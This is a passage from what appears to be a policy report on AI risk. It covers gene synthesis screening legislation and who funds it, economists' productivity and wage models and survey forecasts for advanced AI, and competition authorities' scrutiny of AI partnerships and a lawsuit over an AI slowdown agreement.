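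Congress had not passed S. 3741 or a related House bill, H.R. 10197, by mid-November. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants lawmakers to pass a merged version early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so sponsors would have to introduce the merged version as a new bill.

A law would be harder to undo than a White House policy, which any later president can revise. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written in July 2025 by the AI policy group ARI, warned that "policy whiplash" between administrations could weaken companies' incentive to adopt screening. The White House has since missed its deadline by more than a year.

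The bill has unusually broad support. On June 3, 2026, IFP and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank, organized an open letter asking Congress to make screening and recordkeeping mandatory (GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). FAI's list of signatories includes Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. Executives from DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience also signed, as did Sayash Kapoor, who expects society to change much more slowly than many AI executives do.

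They could agree because the letter makes only a modest claim about AI. It calls the evidence on present-day biosecurity threats "genuinely mixed" and argues that screening would be worthwhile whatever one believes about AI. Their support is therefore less likely to collapse if another trial finds that chatbots don't help novices.

Some of the signatories also stood to gain. The AI executives asked for a rule that would bind a different industry, and a universal rule would impose the same costs on the cheaper competitors of DNA suppliers that already screen. Self-interest does not make the proposal wrong, and it may keep companies involved after public concern fades, but it can also distort the details of a law. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage, among the challenges for screening policy.

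### Who built the tools

People outside government did much of the work behind the government's policy. According to the guide, fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis security. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization, offers a free, open-source screening tool. Tessa Alexanian spent several years building it and advising on policy, then joined Sentinel in November to run its DNA program. SecureDNA, which Esvelt helped found, provides another free tool.

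Nonprofits have also supplied policy advice and practical help. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, cites NTI's work on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis in its paper *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024). The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has a website, *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, that helps suppliers and laboratories comply with the federal government's 2024 framework. The government has also done some of this work through NIST, which has partnered with an engineering biology consortium to develop standards with industry.

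Some of the philanthropic money comes from funders who also support AI safety, including Coefficient Giving, which has been a major funder of biosecurity work at NTI and Johns Hopkins. Those grants paid for much more than screening, so it is unclear what share of the screening work depended on them.

The field is small enough that one funder could easily dominate it. If each of its 50 people cost $350,000 a year, which is IFP's estimate for a technical employee at the American AI testing center, the whole field would cost $17.5 million a year. Coefficient Giving has made more than $150 million in biosecurity grants so far in 2026, over eight times as much. This comparison does not establish who pays the 50 salaries, but because one funder could pay them all, the number of organizations involved is a poor guide to the number of independent funders.

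The motives overlap too. IFP published Sentinel's guide in a series of proposals to prepare the world for advanced AI, and both Sentinel co-founders on FAI's list signed a letter that IFP helped organize. Many of the people involved would probably care about engineered pandemics even if chatbots did not exist. But a funder checking whether outsiders have noticed AI-assisted misuse should not count each of these groups as separate confirmation.

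### Counting the same money twice

The overlap matters because a funder can mistake its own grants for other people's work. Suppose safety funders pay for 60 of the 100 units of screening effort, and all 60 are effective. Government and industry pay for the other 40, and half of those are effective. The effective total is 60 + 20 = 80 units.

Suppose a safety funder sees 100 units of effort in the biosecurity field and assumes that outsiders pay for all of it. Discounting this by half leaves 50 units, and adding the safety community's 60 gives a total of 110, which counts the 60 units twice. The error becomes harmful if safety funders decide that the field is crowded and leave, because they expect 50 effective units to remain when only 20 do.

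Work can continue after its first funder leaves, though. According to the guide, mandatory screening creates sustainable demand for screening tools. By October 2027, suppliers that want customers with federal grants will need verified software, and some will pay for it if the free versions disappear. Philanthropists could then stop funding the software without much harm. From that point on, the software could fairly be counted as covered by other people, whoever paid for the first version, because the value of the next grant depends on what would happen without that grant.

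This argument is much weaker for work with no paying customer. Suppliers may buy screening software, but they have less reason to pay for research that could add to their obligations. The guide found that nobody was working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. Monrad and colleagues repeated the finding in November, a day after the White House created a need for this work by making controls on new machines part of national policy.

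Sentinel is moving into new areas, including automated laboratories, contract research companies and supplies of live pathogens. If the market takes over DNA screening, the philanthropic money now spent on it could fund work in those areas. This would be a useful division of labor, but it differs from the one people usually cite when they leave misuse to others. Safety funders would have to pay for the early years of each project, before a government or an industry sees a reason to.

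### What would remain without the grants

People worried about a misuse-dominated future are right to focus on screening, since it blocks a step that most biological attackers would need. The government's means of carrying it out are harder to judge. Control over research grants gives the government strong leverage, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding." NIST has less than a year to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test both software and suppliers. According to 王, Endy told *Science* that it was uncertain whether the money would arrive. Esvelt also expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers at research institutions.

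The motive for screening looks durable in one sense, because both political parties, the larger DNA suppliers and the AI companies all support screening. But that support did not prevent the delay after May 2025, and a future administration could reopen the whole policy, which calls for a review at least every four years. Until Congress acts, companies deciding whether to invest in screening have to guess what the next president will want.

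Independence from the safety community is the weakest part of the case. The government now has its own policy, and some suppliers screened orders long before AI safety funders took an interest. But philanthropists helped pay for free screening tools and much of the policy work, and most of the new requirements are not yet in force. For late 2026, it seems reasonable to set f, the share of outside effort that counts as coverage, at about 0.2 or 0.3. It could approach one half by 2028 if NIST gets enough money and the major suppliers screen all their customers. Without that money, the philanthropists who helped pay for the screening tools may also have to pay for testing them.

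## Economists' forecasts and models of advanced AI

AI could leave millions of people without an income even if everyone involved obeys the law and, unlike hackers or weapons builders, intends no harm. In a slow or easy-alignment future, economists are the obvious people to foresee this, but how much of the danger they cover depends on how capable they assume AI will become. AI that speeds up a fifth of office work raises different questions from AI that can do almost any job.

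### The task-based calculation

Economists often estimate AI's effect on productivity by splitting the economy's work into tasks. The gain is roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on each. For example, if AI affects a tenth of all work and makes it 20 percent cheaper, the economy can produce about 2 percent more with the same people and machines.

Daron Acemoglu applied this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and expected very little from AI over the following ten years. He assumed that language models could help with 19.9 percent of tasks but that only 23 percent of those would be profitable to automate. On those tasks, AI would cut labor costs by 27 percent, and labor accounted for 57 percent of the total cost. The calculation is

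0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percent over a decade.

The 27 percent came from early studies of call center workers and people doing writing tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who worked either alone or with one of 13 language models. At a fixed price per task, those with a model earned 81 percent more per minute. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8 percent. Merali extended this trend to the middle of the next decade of progress and projected that workers with AI would then be 175 percent more productive than workers without it. He also dropped the 23 percent, because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wage. His calculation, 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, gives a gain of about 20 percent.

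That result is probably too high, because the formula requires a cost saving and Merali used a productivity increase. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive does a task for 36 percent of the old labor cost, a saving of 64 percent. With that figure, the gain is about 7 percent. Restoring the 23 percent reduces it to 1.7 percent. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applied Acemoglu's method to newer evidence and projected a similar gain, 1.5 percent by 2035.

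The answer therefore depends even more on how many tasks are worth automating than on how much time AI saves. Acemoglu's estimate of the former, 23 percent, looks increasingly out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year.

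*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a broader objection, that Acemoglu claimed to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but excluded the most important ones from the start. These may include faster scientific research, which Merali's calculation also leaves out. He notes that the true gain could therefore be much larger.

Merali also found that a strong model can do better alone than with a person. On analytical tasks, the strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 alone. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.35 with it, no matter which model they used. A company might therefore have the model do such tasks alone. If many companies did so, wages and employment would change in ways that Merali's calculation does not include.

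### When machines can do nearly every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. In the model, people can do any task, while machines can do only those below a complexity threshold that rises over time. Producing goods requires all the tasks in combination, so a shortage of one limits how much the others add to output.

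A small version of the model shows why wages can rise for years and then collapse. Suppose the economy has one unit of labor (L = 1) and nine units of machines (K = 9), and that a unit of either gets the same amount done on any task that machines can do. Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, which means that more of one task makes up poorly for less of another, output is

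1 / (a²/K + (1 − a)²/L)

until a reaches K / (K + L), which is 90 percent here. Beyond that point, output is K + L.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% |
| 75% | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 10% |

At first, machines take over some tasks and people move to the others, where their work becomes more valuable because machines produce so much of everything else. The wage peaks at about 4.3, when machines can do just under 70 percent of tasks. By the time they can do 90 percent, so many people are competing for the remaining tasks that an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra machine.

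More machines can help workers for a while. With 90 percent of tasks automated, doubling K to 18 raises the wage from 1 to 3.3, which is why Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. Once machines can do every task, adding more raises output but leaves the wage at 1.

Korinek and Suh simulated several versions of this race. Wages rise forever if automation advances steadily but some tasks can never be automated. If machines can do every task within 20 years, or within five, the economy grows about ten times as fast as usual but wages collapse. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that growth in the 20-year case eventually reaches 18 percent a year and that wages collapse before machines can do every task. In another simulation, AI quickly automates office work but leaves many harder tasks to people. Wages also collapse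 in that case, but they recover once the economy has built enough machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages and expects them to be higher on average than before AGI. Computing power is limited, so a person's work is worth at least something for the computing power it saves. But nobody can earn more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work, while the economy keeps growing as people build more computers. Labor's share of income is at most

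H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and Q is the computing power the economy has. If Q grew to 99 times H, workers would receive at most 1 percent of all income. Korinek and Suh are gloomier than Restrepo about pay, but in both models nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of machines. Who those owners are is partly a matter for competition authorities.

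Some economists doubt that growth would speed up so much. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, summarizes work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti on "weak links", tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. In the small model, the weak links are the tasks that only people can do. If machines can do 90 percent of tasks, output can never exceed 100, however many machines there are. That is still ten times the output in the table, so an economy with weak links could grow a great deal. Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that explosive growth is possible despite such bottlenecks.

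### What economists expect

These models show what follows from an assumption but don't estimate how likely the assumption is. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked economists for probabilities. Its survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, covered 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 forecasters with unusually accurate records and 401 members of the public.

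Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 percent. They also made four sets of forecasts for the American economy, one overall and one assuming each scenario. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050, with the AI company staff and policy researchers combined as "AI experts".

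| Measure | 2025 | Economists, overall | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labor's share of output | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected changes that have historical precedents. They forecast growth of 3.5 percent, a little below the average for 1951 to 1973. They also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall below 60 percent, as it was before many women took paid jobs. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent in 2023 and the highest share since the late 1930s.

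The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, and the pooled forecast gave about a 14 percent chance that fewer than 45 percent of adults would be in the labor force in 2050. The economists also gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance of happening, so the chance of both was about 2 percent.

About 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Two of the 69 economists came from a group chosen for being well known. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location, but they could not adjust for how interested people already were in AI. The economists answered before most of AI's recent successes in mathematics, and many would probably now consider the slow scenario less likely. That might not change their economic forecasts much, because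 they disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how capable AI would become.

### Jobs and productivity so far

The American economy in 2026 looks much more like the economists' overall forecast than like their rapid scenario. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) uses a Federal Reserve model to estimate how data centers have affected GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on them and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. But Furman assumes that the United States imported three-quarters of this extra spending, and imports don't add to American GDP. The remaining quarter is about 0.3 percent of GDP, the same as the model's estimate of the total effect.

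Furman estimates that the rise in AI company shares roughly doubled the effect to 0.6 percent and that the two together lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Using national accounts for 2025, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that AI investment contributed less to GDP growth after subtracting imports.

Furman's estimate covers only the demand that AI creates through investment and share prices. It leaves out any increase in what workers can produce, and he calls the signs of such an increase "debatable and not large". Official data support his caution. According to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, labor productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent in the year to March 2026, but a measure of total productivity that adjusts for how hard companies use their existing workers and equipment grew by only 0.07 percent. *AI,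 Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that most companies' use of AI is still shallow and that measured gains are smaller than the ones executives perceive.

The evidence of AI's effect on jobs is mixed. Karger and colleagues cite an American study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other jobs. A Danish study found a similar decline, but the decline was not linked to whether employers had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls it premature to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. Carollo and colleagues accept that AI has had some effect on young workers and a few occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come.

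Stable economic data today do little to settle the disagreement about the long run. In the small model, wages keep rising until machines can do more than two-thirds of tasks, so rising wages would be a poor reason to rule out a later collapse.

### The case for caution and the critics' answer

Economists in the survey most often defended their modest forecasts by pointing to how slowly technology spreads. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to change the economy. Many also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. History supports their forecasts, since even the computer boom of the late 1990s added only about 0.65 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

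Critics can answer that electricity still needed people to run the factories it powered, while a technology that replaces people in nearly every task might spread faster and affect wages differently. The rapid scenario makes this objection harder to dismiss, because the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent nearly 20 years after AI surpasses people at most tasks in 2030. Delays in adoption could explain a slow start, but explaining such modest growth by 2050 requires further assumptions, such as strict regulation or lasting weak links. However, no group in the survey, including the AI experts, had a median forecast close to the growth of about 30 percent a year that some researchers consider possible.

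Economists can reasonably be cautious in their central forecasts, but they should also study outcomes they consider less likely. A 14 percent chance that AI will surpass people at most tasks within a few years would justify a lot of research on how to respond. No one seems to have published a count of how much economic research on AI considers near-complete automation. The Federal Reserve's recent work gives some indication of official priorities. Carollo and colleagues exclude future effects from their paper, while a July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) proposes indicators for detecting a transformation once it begins.

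Some economists have tried to widen the field. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda on transformative AI, AI capable of changing the economy as a whole. Besides growth and the distribution of income, it covers decision-making power, geopolitics and the transition to transformative AI. They also edited the National Bureau of Economic Research volume that contains Restrepo's chapter. In *Discussion*, their published response to that chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which lets economists debate its effects rigorously. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends involving economists in forecasting because computer scientists still make most of the forecasts.

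### Power, taxes and speed

The growth models leave out politics, even where they have alarming political implications. Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on from work that people value for other reasons, and concludes that machines will eventually be able to do all of the first kind, which includes national security and policing. Soldiers and police officers can refuse a dictator's orders, but in the model they are only inputs to production. Workers who receive 1 percent of income would also have little leverage over a government, since a strike would cost it almost nothing in tax revenue. *Gradual Disempowerment* discusses this loss of bargaining power.

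Economists know more about redistribution, but mostly within one country. In a typical proposal, the government taxes the owners of machines and pays everyone an income. But if the data centers and their owners are in the United States, a call center worker in Manila who loses a job to AI has no claim on the revenue. Karger and colleagues cite research that AI could concentrate profits in the richest economies and close off the path by which poorer countries have grown. They also cite work finding that taxes on capital become more important as wages shrink, but are hard to collect when capital can move abroad. All six policies in their survey were for the United States alone.

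The policies that economists like best would work less well if AI advanced quickly. In the survey, 72 percent of economists supported retraining for displaced workers, with grants for up to two years, while 37 percent supported a universal basic income and 14 percent a job guarantee. Retraining makes sense if AI replaces some occupations and creates others, but in Korinek and Suh's five-year scenario, a worker could spend two years learning a new occupation and have it automated soon afterward. Several economists in the survey recognized that retraining programs might not keep up. But Karger and colleagues asked about support for each policy in general, so the percentages don't show what economists would recommend in a rapid transition.

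Korinek and Suh studied whether to slow automation. They found that slowing it could greatly benefit workers, but that the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output. Someone would have to impose the delay on companies and rival countries, and their model does not address that political problem.

### Advice without authority

Economists can measure change well, using official statistics and the large research staffs at central banks, but they have almost no means of acting on what they find. The Federal Reserve can lower interest rates if AI causes unemployment, but it can't tax data centers or pay people an income. The economists in the survey knew this and gave each of the six policies a low chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

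Economists will probably remain motivated to study jobs, wages and growth, because governments and investors need forecasts of them every year. They are less interested in near-complete automation, because there are no data on it yet and central banks have to make decisions about the current economy.

This work also varies in how independent it is of the safety community. The Federal Reserve's work on current conditions would continue without that community. But Coefficient Giving funded both Merali's experiment and the survey by Karger and colleagues. Korinek and Suh are affiliated with GovAI, a research group on AI governance, and Restrepo advises Anthropic on economics. These ties don't discredit the results, but safety funders would be wrong to count all of this work as the effort of other communities.

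For job losses and falling wages in a slow future, f could plausibly be about 0.3, since the research is strong but governments may ignore it. For the political effects of near-complete automation, f is probably below 0.05, but safety funders may be able to raise it cheaply. Karger and colleagues paid economists $100 an hour for at most ten hours, so the 90 who completed the survey, some of whom were later excluded from the sample, received at most $90,000 before prizes. Similar sums could pay economists to work out how countries might share the tax on data centers, although legislatures would still have to agree.

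## Competition authorities and the AI partnerships

If the owners of machines eventually receive nearly all income, as some economists' models predict, the number of owners and whether they compete will matter. Competition authorities can influence both through their powers over monopolies and mergers, and also enforce laws against agreements between rivals to hold back products. Several large technology companies invested billions of dollars in AI developers without buying them, which was an unusual test of the authorities' merger powers.

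### When an investment counts as a merger

An authority reviewing a deal normally asks whether it is a merger, which market it affects, and whether it would substantially reduce competition there. Suppose a supermarket chain buys the only other supermarket in town. The chain now controls its rival, the market is groceries within driving distance, and shoppers who dislike the prices have nowhere else to shop.

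A technology company might fund an AI developer, rent it computers and license its models without getting enough votes to run it. If a competition authority decides that the partnership doesn't give the company control of the developer, there is no merger to review, even if the partnership makes it much harder for other companies to compete.

*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains the three levels of control that British law recognizes. A company with material influence can affect another company's policy, one with de facto control can determine it, and one with legal control owns a controlling interest. The CMA can review a deal when an investor reaches one of these levels for the first time or moves up to a higher one. The target must also have enough sales in the UK, or the two companies must together supply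 more than 25 percent of some product or service. The CMA has four months to refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation, counted from the merger or from when the important facts become public, whichever is later.

### Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2025

Microsoft made its first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, in July 2019. The CMA believes that this gave Microsoft material influence, but its merger staff saw no reason to investigate at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023 and sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again declined to investigate, because Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and the new agreements hadn't changed that. By then the deadline for reviewing the 2019 influence had passed.

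On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him two days later and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. By November 21 OpenAI had announced his return and a largely new board. On December 8 the CMA began investigating whether Microsoft had moved from material influence over OpenAI to de facto control.

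The CMA first examined Microsoft's role in running OpenAI. Microsoft was the largest investor, with more than $13 billion, but had no right to appoint a director. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced the events of November 2023 but had not driven them. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but the board had given the company less than an hour's notice of his dismissal, and OpenAI's own staff and executives also pressured the board.

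Computing power gave Microsoft more leverage. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier, which limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the CMA's decision, Microsoft announced looser terms. It kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, but OpenAI could now build data centers with other companies, including through the Stargate project, which planned to invest an initial $100 billion. Microsoft remained the only cloud supplier for OpenAI's API, which customers use to build on its models.

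Microsoft also had an exclusive license to OpenAI's technology, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. However, OpenAI later made a deal with Apple and raised money from new investors.

On March 5, 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not determine its commercial policy. Microsoft had reached that level of influence in 2019, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA therefore did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition, and it said the decision did not mean there were no competition concerns. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal inquiry opened only the day before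 the decision. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) reports around 14 months of scrutiny before that.

OpenAI's and Microsoft's accounts are a good reason to give authorities access to internal documents. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage over critical inputs. Microsoft acknowledged having had material influence since 2019, but this had little consequence for the company because the deadline for reviewing that influence had passed.

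The CMA's reasoning on control is persuasive, since OpenAI would probably not have sought other suppliers and investors if Microsoft fully controlled it. But the timing of the case shows that an authority looking only for a sudden change in control can miss influence that becomes important because the technology does, a weakness that matters in a slow future. In 2019 the investment seemed too small to matter in Britain, in 2023 it seemed to change nothing, and by 2025 Microsoft's hold had loosened. The investigation may have encouraged Microsoft to loosen its terms, although OpenAI's growing need for computing power could explain the change by itself.

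### The American study of three partnerships

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) avoided having to define a merger by doing a study. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it demand information from companies without accusing them of anything. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The orders covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC, the investors had put a total of more than $20 billion into the three partnerships.

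The staff report, released on January 17, 2025, found that the partnerships gave the investing technology companies consultation rights, some control and exclusivity, in varying degrees (*FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships*, 2025). The investors also received sensitive technical and business information that other companies might not get. All three develop AI themselves, so a developer may be showing its plans to a competitor that also supplies its computers.

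The partnerships could also harm other companies. MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) reports that FTC staff warned the partnerships might affect access to computing resources and engineering talent. According to the FTC, Lina Khan, its chair at the time, said such deals could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

The FTC staff report addresses who gains power from the partnerships more directly than the CMA's decision does. But it describes effects that might happen, and it cannot make a company change a contract. Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Ferguson now chairs the FTC, so the report's warnings may carry less weight there than they did under Khan.

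A broader market investigation can also cover companies that have not merged. While the CMA was finishing its review, it was separately investigating cloud services. In January 2025 it provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in renting out the specialized computers that AI developers need. Those positions could give the three companies leverage over many developers, regardless of how much of any one developer they owned.

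### Chips and Hugging Face

Authorities are now looking closely at the companies that supply AI developers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) describes the main cases in progress in the United States and the European Union.

| Case | Who is examining it | Concern or legal issue | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face | US Justice Department | Nvidia could tie developers to its own chips and software | Inquiry reported in October 2026 |
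| The same purchase | EU regulators | Whether the site would stay open to other chipmakers | Scrutiny of a pledge by Nvidia |
| Arm's move into data center chips | FTC | Arm could use its control of essential processor designs against rivals | Investigation reported in May 2026 |
| Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai | European Court of Justice | Whether the EU could review such a small company's sale | Ruling expected on December 16, 2026 |

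Hugging Face matters here because it hosts and distributes AI models that other people build. Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company and has pledged to keep it open and hardware-neutral. Regulators could make that pledge a binding condition of the purchase, but they would then have to check for years whether the site quietly favored Nvidia's chips. Blocking the purchase would require less supervision. Ten civil society organizations have asked European authorities to investigate, arguing that Europe could go from depending on a few companies' models to depending on one company's chips.

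European regulators may not have the authority to review the purchase. They can normally review a deal only if at least two of the companies each have EU sales above €250 million. Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is $150 million, and its price is about 86 times that. Because the threshold counts only current sales, it can miss a company bought for what it may become. The Run:ai ruling should help settle whether regulators can review such deals anyway. It could also determine how early they can act in a slow future, where a small supplier may become essential over ten years.

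High prices are a more familiar reason to worry about market power. Bologa cites the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey, who argue that market power in AI does "double harm" by lowering displaced workers' wages and raising the price of AI. A translator who loses work to a model might at least benefit from cheaper services, but not if the model's owner keeps the savings.

### Market power and political power

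Market power is a company's ability to charge more, or offer something worse, without losing many customers to rivals. Political power includes control over an army, a government or the information citizens receive about them. A company can have both, but competition authorities have a mandate to deal only with market power. When the CMA asked whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI's policy, it meant policy on "the behaviour of the target entity in the marketplace".

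Suppose a government wants to buy software that identifies protesters, and three AI companies compete to sell it. Competition should make the software cheaper and more accurate. A competition authority might step in if the companies secretly agreed to overcharge, but it would have no reason to object to the software's purpose.

Having several suppliers can still limit political power. If one company ran all of an army's AI, its chief executive could threaten to switch it off. A second supplier would weaken that threat. But a ruler whose first supplier refuses to help with a crackdown can turn to a competitor. In a future where AI does what it is told, preventing somebody from using it to seize power therefore requires limits on what governments and companies may do with AI, as well as a competitive market.

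The dispute at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how much the CMA's question left out. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which existed to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, tried to remove the chief executive and was largely replaced within two weeks. Staff and executives had joined Microsoft in pressing for his return, which the CMA took as evidence that Microsoft was not in control. But for someone worried about who could restrain an AI company, a board that so many people with a stake in the company could overrule is at least as troubling as control by Microsoft.

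### Whether more competitors make AI safer

The EU's antitrust chief, Teresa Ribera, thinks competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. There are good reasons to agree, since with competition customers can leave a careless company, a fault in one model doesn't reach everyone, and no single chief executive decides how the technology develops. In the earlier blackout example, the shared fault would have done much less damage if the power companies had bought their software from four suppliers.

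But competition can also make developers hurry. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) point out that recent leaps in AI came partly from companies trying to build more powerful models than their rivals. They add that the White House does not want to lose the American lead over China, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have been heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings. A company that spends six more months on testing could lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

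Whether more competition makes AI safer depends on the main danger. If each company had a 2 percent chance per year of releasing a model that gives a terrorist decisive help, the yearly risk would be 2 percent with one company and almost 10 percent with five independent ones. If competition also made each company careless enough to double its own risk, the total would rise to more than 18 percent. In a misuse-dominated future, the least careful company matters most, and adding competitors can be harmful. In an easy-alignment future, the main danger is that one person or company controls too much, and competitors help to prevent that.

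Safety rules could make this trade-off less severe. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told Huamani and Chan that AI companies could measure success as airlines do, by being on time and not crashing. Airlines compete hard on price, but they must all meet safety standards, so none can drop them to win passengers. Competition authorities can protect competition, but they cannot write safety standards.

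### A slowdown that became a lawsuit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety without breaking the law. He also offered independent evaluators desks, badges and company laptops at Anthropic, and the right to publish their findings. Altman said OpenAI would offer evaluators the same.

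An AI company can let evaluators in without consulting anyone, but slowing down is harder. A company that waits alone may fall behind, and an agreement to wait together looks like a cartel. Customers pay more for bread when four bakeries agree to bake less of it, and subscribers may pay the same price for a worse product if four AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly.

Four consumers made this argument in a class action on September 18. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an agreement between competitors that violates section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. They want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times the harm they can prove.

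Without leaked emails, the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver proves the companies knew about the legal risk, though they do not say that the safety concerns are fake. Whether or not a court accepts this argument, it gives companies a reason to avoid asking for permission in public.

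Many antitrust experts think an exemption is unnecessary. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of a group of anonymous experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. Under a test called the rule of reason, American courts can already weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would be likely to challenge the plan. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

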